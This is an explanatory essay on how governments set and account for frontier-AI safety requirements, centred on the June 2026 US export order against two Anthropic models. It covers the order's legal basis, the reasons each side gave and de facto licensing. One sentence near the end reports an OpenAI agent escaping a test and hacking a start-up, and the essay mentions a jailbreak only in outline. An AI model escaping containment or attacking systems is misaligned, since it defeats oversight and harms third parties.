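# Transparency and accountability in how governments set safety requirements for frontier AI models

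## What a government safety requirement is, and what accountability asks of it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A model that can find and repair software flaws can also help criminals exploit them, so governments have taken an interest in what developers do before and after they release a model. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. A safety requirement is a safeguard that a government makes a developer adopt, whether by law, order or pressure that is hard to refuse. Governments sometimes require too little or the wrong thing, and accountability concerns who can make them explain their choice and correct it.

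Some safeguards are built into the product. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as for a nerve agent recipe, and add filters, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past these defences. Other safeguards control how a model is released. Before release, evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, for instance by having it try to break into a practice computer network. Developers may also limit access to chosen users at first, such as companies that defend banks or power grids. Once a model is in use, the developer must tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong, which is called incident reporting. In an audit, an outside firm checks whether the developer follows its own safety rules.

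### The instruments, from statute to handshake

The most formal way to require a safeguard is a statute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law covers even companies that have only begun to train a high-compute model. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law mostly requires disclosure and leaves each developer to write its own framework.

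A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power the legislature has given it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office will be able to change the details without a new vote of the legislature, which is useful when the technology moves quickly but is also a reason to watch how the office works.

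Technical standards and codes of practice detail how to meet a duty that a law states in general terms. A code is not binding by itself. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but they must meet the underlying duties in the EU AI Act either way. Following the Code gives them a recognised way to show that they do.

A government can also set a requirement by writing to a single company. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department can privately inform a firm that it needs an export licence for an activity that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department does not publish these "is-informed" letters, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes as a fairly regular tool for controlling semiconductor sales to China. In June 2026 the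 government, most likely using the same power, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

A government can attach conditions to what it buys. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the closest federal example, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that directs national security agencies to make sure any AI system they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A developer can avoid such a condition by giving up sales to those agencies.

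The least formal type of requirement is an agreement that both sides call voluntary. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, promising internal controls and independent audits. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) that the administration had announced no means of enforcing it. The White House set deadlines in December in a post on the social network X. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

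The form of an instrument is a poor guide to how much it demands, though it does indicate fairly well how much the public will learn about it. California's statute, for example, went through a legislature in public, but it mainly requires companies to write things down and report them. A private letter from the Commerce Department can take a product away from most of the world's users within a day.

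The US federal government has mostly relied on informal requirements, with one exception. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order required developers of major AI systems to share vital information, including safety test results, with the Commerce Department. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that, when the duty took effect, companies did not yet have to meet a common standard for the tests. Because the requirement rested on an executive order, President Donald Trump was able to end it by rescinding the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Federal policy has since relied largely on voluntary testing, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier models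 to replace the order. The Congressional Research Service observed that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI neither provided for public transparency nor covered every frontier developer.

### Who can compel what

The US body that tests frontier models is a small unit of the Commerce Department, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most documents about its work call it CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards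 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* consists of voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It includes no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

CAISI has access to models because developers agree to provide it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024, and the government later renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied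 versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could measure the model's underlying capabilities.

It is less clear who the center answers to. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two unnamed former officials who said the center's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center in the spring, and that three of the center's senior people were to move to the White House. Critics fear that politics will bias the center's findings, while others expect closeness to the president to give it more influence and perhaps more money. The center has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent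 director.

The Commerce Department's export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has much stronger powers. It can require a licence before a company exports a technology or gives a foreign national access to it, and a company that wilfully ignores the requirement commits a crime. But export law only governs who may receive a technology, so the bureau has no direct authority to require a filter or a test for a model's American users. It can still require safeguards indirectly, by withholding an export licence until the developer makes changes.

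Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), brought two security bodies into government work on frontier AI. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", in consultation with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office. The order gives neither body the power to license models. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, is also one of the two officials Lutnick invited to help run CAISI, so ONCD's influence is wider than its legal powers.

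The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The EU AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is closer to CAISI, the American center. It has no statutory power over developers and tests their models by agreement. Its budget is about eight times as large as CAISI's.

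### What accountability means

In 1085 William I of England required landholders to account to the crown for what they owned. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a standard work on the concept, traces the word to such bookkeeping and notes that the relationship has since reversed, with citizens now expecting the authorities to give the account. AI policy involves both kinds of accountability. A developer accounts to the government when it sends test results to a ministry, and the government gives an account when a minister has to justify to a court or parliament why the company had to send them.

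Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, thought "accountability" had come to mean anything good in government, and proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could check. In his definition, an actor, such as an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

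Scholars disagree about the last condition, that the actor may face consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens answered that the possibility of a penalty, even if nobody ever imposes it, separates being held to account from volunteering information. But he chose the milder word "consequences" over "sanctions", because an ombudsman who cannot punish can still win redress, and an audit office that only exposes waste can leave it to parliament to act.

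CAISI's recent history shows how the definition applies. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Congress controls the center's funding and can change its mandate, so this exchange could amount to accountability if someone has to answer. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the center, it received a general statement about American leadership, according to ABC News. A journalist can be a forum in Bovens's sense, but the White House felt no obligation to explain itself to the AP.

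Transparency is distinct from accountability. Bovens treated open government as a precondition of accountability but not enough to achieve it, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to defend it before a body that can judge it. A government may publish a rule in full, for example, and still give those under it no way to contest it. Accountability can also exist with very little transparency. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works almost entirely in secret, yet its judges can question the government about a classified surveillance programme, refuse permission and demand an explanation of breaches. This arrangement is weakened by the fact that the judges usually hear only the government's side.

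Consultation is also distinct from accountability, because officials ask companies or the public for their views before making a decision, while accountability, for Bovens, concerns decisions already made. He allowed that the two are linked in practice, because officials who expect to be questioned later tend to decide more carefully.

### Six questions to ask of any requirement

The definition turns into a working test through six questions.

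1. By what authority does the government act? A court can only tell whether an official has gone too far if it knows which law the official relied on.
2. What does the government publish? Developers cannot plan around a rule they have not seen, and outsiders cannot criticise it. The White House finished its framework for testing new models in August 2026 and, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next month, did not release it.
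3. What evidence does it rely on? A requirement may answer a danger that does not exist, or leave a real one as large as before.
4. Who chose the acceptable risk, the level of remaining danger at which a model may go out? No safeguard brings the danger to zero. Tests can estimate what is left, but whether that is tolerable is a judgement about values, and somebody makes it even when nobody admits to it.
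5. Whom did the government hear? The companies know the most about their models and also have the most money at stake, while the people who would suffer from an accident are seldom in the room.
6. Who can review the decision, and change it? Without such a body, good answers to everything else depend on the goodwill of the officials concerned.

Only the last of these questions is directly about a forum. The others are about what a forum needs to do its work. Consultation, for example, puts objections on the record, so a judge can later compare them with the official's reasons.

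American car safety has a settled answer to each. Congress gave the federal government authority over vehicle standards in 1966. Officials at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars with dummies inside, analyse the data, share it with the public and set national standards. ABC News has contrasted this with the testing of AI. The agency chooses how much protection to demand, within limits set by statute, through a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone and answers the important ones. In 1981 it revoked a rule that would have obliged carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers sued, and in 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court sent the decision back. It held that the agency had failed to explain why it had not simply required airbags, but it did not rule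 that cars needed them. The government issued a new rule the following year.

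## Legal authority and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The argument in the airbag case was about the highway safety agency's reasons, since nobody doubted that Congress had given it power over cars. With frontier models, people often question whether the official had the power at all. Legal authority is a power that a law grants to a particular body, for a particular purpose and within stated limits. For example, a health inspector may close a restaurant because of rats. If she closes it to make the owner repair the fire escape, she is using her power for a job the legislature gave to somebody else, even if the fire escape is dangerous.

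The US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 raises the same difficulty. The department used export law, which controls who may receive American technology, but the result was new safeguards on a product that Americans also used.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the dispute, the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

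Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak of Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' frontier models.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report was reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was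 necessary. In export law, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own engineers.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and that night it turned both models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

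Talks followed almost at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter listed the institutions in an annex and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, but it left Fable 5 blocked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

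Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June in a third letter, which the law firm Spencer Fane describes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

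Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. Although the licence requirement had gone, Anthropic wrote in its 30 June post that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

### The reasons each side gave

Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the government had given no official explanation nearly a week after the order. The fullest account of its reasoning came from David Sacks, in a post on X the day after the order. Sacks was formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI and now co-chairs the president's science advisory council. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks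 said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He wrote that the company had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, so he could not see how it could call a jailbreak of it minor (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and had lost it the government's trust.

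Lutnick gave his own reasons mainly in the letters that relaxed the order. On 26 June he cited "significant progress" in the talks. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the technology would reach the wrong hands, and that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for the chosen partners. His spokesman, Benno Kass, pointed to how quickly the department had dealt with its concerns.

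In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's call, but said the order relied on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler said that was a job for another part of the department and named CAISI.

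Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Before the release, it said, the US government, the British institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a flaw of this kind, new releases would stop across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

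The disagreement is partly technical and partly about whether the government asked Anthropic for a repair before issuing the order, and whether Anthropic refused. Sacks said both happened. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions no such request. If Sacks is right, the order looks much more like a last resort. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether there had been a request and a refusal, in a letter published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

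### The law the letter relied on

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main source of power over "dual-use" items, civilian goods and technologies that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the bureau puts an item on a public list under a classification number, and exporters check whether they need a licence to send it to a given country.

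An "is-informed" letter bypasses the list. Lutnick cited two provisions in his letter, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Before the letter became public, it was reasonable to assume that he had instead used the power that concerns weapons of mass destruction.

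The order also depended on the deemed-export rule, which counts any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. If a company in Texas shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its office, for example, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Without the rule, the department could have stopped Anthropic from sending a model abroad, but not from letting a foreign employee in San Francisco work on it.

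### The government's case, premise by premise

The government has not published a legal argument for the order. The letter's citations imply one, however, and it needs four premises:

1. The model is a technology that export law can control.
2. A foreign person who uses a model on Anthropic's servers receives an export.
3. A private letter is enough to impose the licence requirement.
4. The security finding was sufficient under the provisions the letter cites.

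The first is easiest to defend for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who considers the order's legal basis at least plausible, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written three days after the order.

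In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that added model weights to the export control list, though the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. According to Tech Policy Press, legal disputes over encryption in the 1990s had already settled that export law can apply to intangible goods such as code.

Lutnick's letter named the models, though, not their weights. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item. The definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, well before AI models like these existed. The government could respond by relying on the weights instead, and would probably win. It would gain little, because the weights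 never leave Anthropic's servers and a control on them would reach the company's foreign staff but no ordinary customer.

The shutdown of the public service therefore depends on whether using a model counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as falling outside export control. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use within the law, which suggests its members thought the law did not yet cover it.

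The government's best reply is that enough access to a model can give away part of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. With much effort, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

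Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat the model's answers as the technology. Instructions for a cyberattack might be information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool, and the model does release its answers to the user. This is a better argument, since officials feared dangerous answers. But it supports a control on those answers, and Lutnick's letter did not mention answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The House vote proves little by itself, because Congress sometimes passes a bill only to remove doubt about an existing power. The bureau's own opinions are harder to explain away, and they make this the weakest part of the government's case.

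The government has a stronger case for using a private letter. The regulations provide for such letters, the bureau has sent them to chip exporters for years, and a public rule would have taken far longer. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications go through.

The difficulty is the letter's breadth, which Just Security called unprecedented. Earlier letters usually concerned particular customers. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while the order shut out every foreign person, including programmers in Canada. On the interim controls, the four House members noted that section 4817(b)(2) requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether Lutnick had complied.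 A defender might say that interim controls are for emergencies that leave no time for notice. Kessler's point about sign-off does not settle the matter, because it concerns the letters and not the rules for emerging technologies.

Mayer Brown doubts much of the order but accepts that there was public evidence for its finding of an unacceptable security risk. Any military intelligence service would want a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. But the danger officials described in public was a jailbreak, which both domestic criminals and foreign spies could use, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which by Anthropic's account could find the same flaws, stayed on sale.

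Another reported concern fits the legal test better. According to Semafor, US officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If this was the real reason for the order, it would support a finding about diversion, but a letter about that company would have addressed the concern.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

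The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that was using Fable 5 to build drafting software for litigators. All of its developers except its founder, Arthur Rothrock, work from Canada. On 23 June the company sued the federal government in Washington, DC, and asked the court to cancel the order and suspend it in the meantime.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US sanctions. Legion also argued that the model was "informational material", a category that Congress has protected from controls under the sanctions statute. That argument would matter more if the government had used that statute. Export control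 has its own exception for software already in wide circulation, but Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without distributing the software.

The case ended without a decision on any of this. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), a sworn statement for a later public-records lawsuit, says that Legion voluntarily dismissed its case after the government withdrew the order on 30 June and access returned. The suit had lasted little more than a week. It is unknown whether it influenced the withdrawal, since the talks with Anthropic were already well advanced.

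Anthropic was not a party. It was already in court over the Pentagon's separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but it negotiated over the export order and thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A company that needs a licence from an official has an obvious reason not to sue that official. As a result, no court has tested the department's reading of the law, and the department can use it again.

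### Export law as a lever for safeguards

Taken literally, the order did little about the jailbreak. It did not bar an American hacker in the United States from using Fable 5, because he was not a foreign person. He lost access only because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. If it had been able to, every American user could still have exploited the flaw, while Anthropic's foreign researchers would have lost access to the model they were supposed to repair. On 15 June Rozenshtein warned about the effect on these researchers, and eleven days later Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction.

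Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak by training a new filter during the talks, which applies to Americans and foreigners alike. The government obtained the filter indirectly, through the licence requirement. This is not necessarily improper, because export licences often carry conditions and a better filter could be a reasonable condition for exporting a powerful model. Anthropic's promises about future releases are harder to justify this way, because they concern models that did not yet exist and that no licence requirement covered.

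Some critics think export law cannot work for frontier models. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls function only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port where officials can check serial numbers. The June 2026 case fits that view poorly, because the developer's servers are an effective chokepoint for a hosted model, and Anthropic cut off access within hours. However, Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners, which is all the law requires.

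Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the problem to export law's focus on things that move from one place to another. A hosted model stays where it is while people elsewhere use its capabilities. Officials can stretch the law's existing categories to cover hosted models, but those categories contain no standard for judging safeguards. The act and the regulations can help an official decide whether China should have a machine tool, but not how many jailbreaks are too many. Lutnick did not define "appropriate safeguards" either.

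The best defence of the order is urgency. If officials honestly believed on 12 June that criminals or hostile states were about to get a powerful hacking tool, they could not reasonably wait for Congress, and using an imperfect legal power was better than not acting. This is a fair argument for acting first and explaining later, but it does not account for why the government still had not published its criteria when it lifted the order, after Anthropic had fixed the flaw and the emergency was over.

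### What the government could have used instead

Lutnick's closest alternative was a narrower letter requiring a licence only for users connected with military intelligence in the countries that section 744.22 covers, or only for the weights. Either version would have been much easier to defend in court but would have left the jailbreak available to other users.

He could also have published a rule. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category in the control list, 0Y521, where the bureau could describe the capabilities that worry it. Every developer would then have known which capabilities were restricted, and Anthropic's competitors would have faced the same restrictions. The bureau would first have needed to work out the technical details, and it would still have had to show that remote use is an export.

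Sanctions law covers transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But according to the Harvard essay, it is an even weaker basis for the June order. Congress has barred its use against informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A related executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology also offers little support, because it was aimed at imports.

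The government could also use persuasion, which by Sacks's account it tried first with Anthropic, without success. Persuasion worked with OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, called for a voluntary process for reviewing new models, but the details were not due until August.

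The government had no statute that let it suspend a dangerous model for everyone, on stated grounds and with a way to appeal. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model under the EU AI Act. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a proper American framework. Days before the order, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous releases, with protection against political favouritism. In July Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who had written to Lutnick, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) linked the bill to a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a start-up.

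Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

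## When a voluntary arrangement works as a requirement

Kessler's remark about "tools" connected a review of new models that developers may decline with an export power that can take a model off the market. The Trump administration had kept the two apart on paper. Whether an arrangement is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. If the company loses only what the arrangement offered, such as a free test by government experts, it had a real choice. If officials use another power against it, or if the company has good reason to expect that they will, the arrangement works as a requirement. Expectation counts because the company has to decide before it knows how officials will respond.

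The commitments that AI companies made to President Biden were clearly voluntary, since Apple stayed out for about a year with no known consequence. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Much of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on frontier models, gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework.

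Under Section 3(a), the agencies measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which it becomes a covered frontier model. Before deciding whether a model has crossed it, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model qualifies. The designation alone does not oblige the developer to do anything.

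Section 3(b) lists what developers "would be able to" do under the framework. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protection for trade secrets. They can also work with officials to select trusted partners, the organisations that may use the model before its general release. This early access is meant to let defenders repair their systems first, and the order elsewhere mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

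In the text published in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. A developer could hand over a model on 1 September, give the partners access on 1 October and still have no date for general sale. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that nobody has defined when the period starts, what would justify extending it or what happens when it ends.

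Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's later actions a "stark contradiction" of this clause. That goes too far as a reading of the text. The clause limits what officials can do under section 3, but Lutnick relied on export law, and section 5(a) preserves all of agencies' statutory powers, so the clause does not protect developers from the Commerce Department.

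Section 5(c), a clause found in most executive orders, provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. So if officials made the review compulsory, a developer could not sue them for breaking the promise in section 3(c). It could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, because section 5(c) does not remove rights from other sources.

### The argument that this is licensing

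Adam Conner wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In October, he again called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also criticized the arrangement, describing it as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

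Conner concedes that no single step by the administration creates a licensing system, but he argues that together the steps amount to one. His argument depends on what a developer stands to lose.

One possible loss is government business, and federal agencies are large customers. The Pentagon has been in dispute with Anthropic since February, after the company tried to negotiate the terms for supplying AI for classified systems. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for such work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The Pentagon also helped design the framework, through the NSA.

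A developer could also lose its product, as Anthropic did on 12 June. Two weeks later, as OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the "bad news" that the company was replacing its planned open launch with a limited preview at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

Officials also have control over who gets a model first. Ropes & Gray warns that selecting trusted partners could create a tiered market in which some companies get the best models early. About 100 organisations had such access by August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Conner imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee access before an election and keeps out its Democratic counterpart. There is no sign that anything like this has happened. But even if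 officials act in good faith, a security firm that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can sell services they cannot. Developers also have reason to stay on good terms with officials who help decide which customers they may serve.

OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence of how much these pressures matter, but it is mixed. Dent (2026) reported on 5 June, in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, that OpenAI had already said it would comply with the executive order. That was a week before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, so fear of a similar shutdown cannot explain why OpenAI accepted the review.

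The limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to call voluntary. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the administration wanted to approve access customer by customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but it also objected publicly. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes its statement that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI gave up a planned launch for a procedure it disliked, under a framework that did not exist yet, two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest products. Anthropic's experience probably influenced that decision, although OpenAI has not said so.

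### What companies get from taking part

The main reply is that developers benefit considerably from the review and would want it without any threat. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has capabilities no private company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons. A developer can test whether its model finds software flaws, but it usually cannot tell, as the NSA might, which of those flaws a foreign intelligence service already exploits.

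A voluntary arrangement is also quick to set up. Duball describes an impasse in Congress, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force. Officials and developers can revise a voluntary test whenever a new kind of model appears, while an outdated statute stays in force until legislators amend it. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, and notes that companies could advertise that their models had completed it.

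These benefits explain why a company might agree to a review, but not whether it could safely refuse. Ropes & Gray describes another way the choice could disappear, even without threats from officials. Once most developers take part, the review may become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts and customers expect of a responsible company. A developer that skipped it would then struggle to defend itself after an accident. This pressure is real, but it is the ordinary result of an industry adopting a good practice, and it would exist even if the government had no power over the company.

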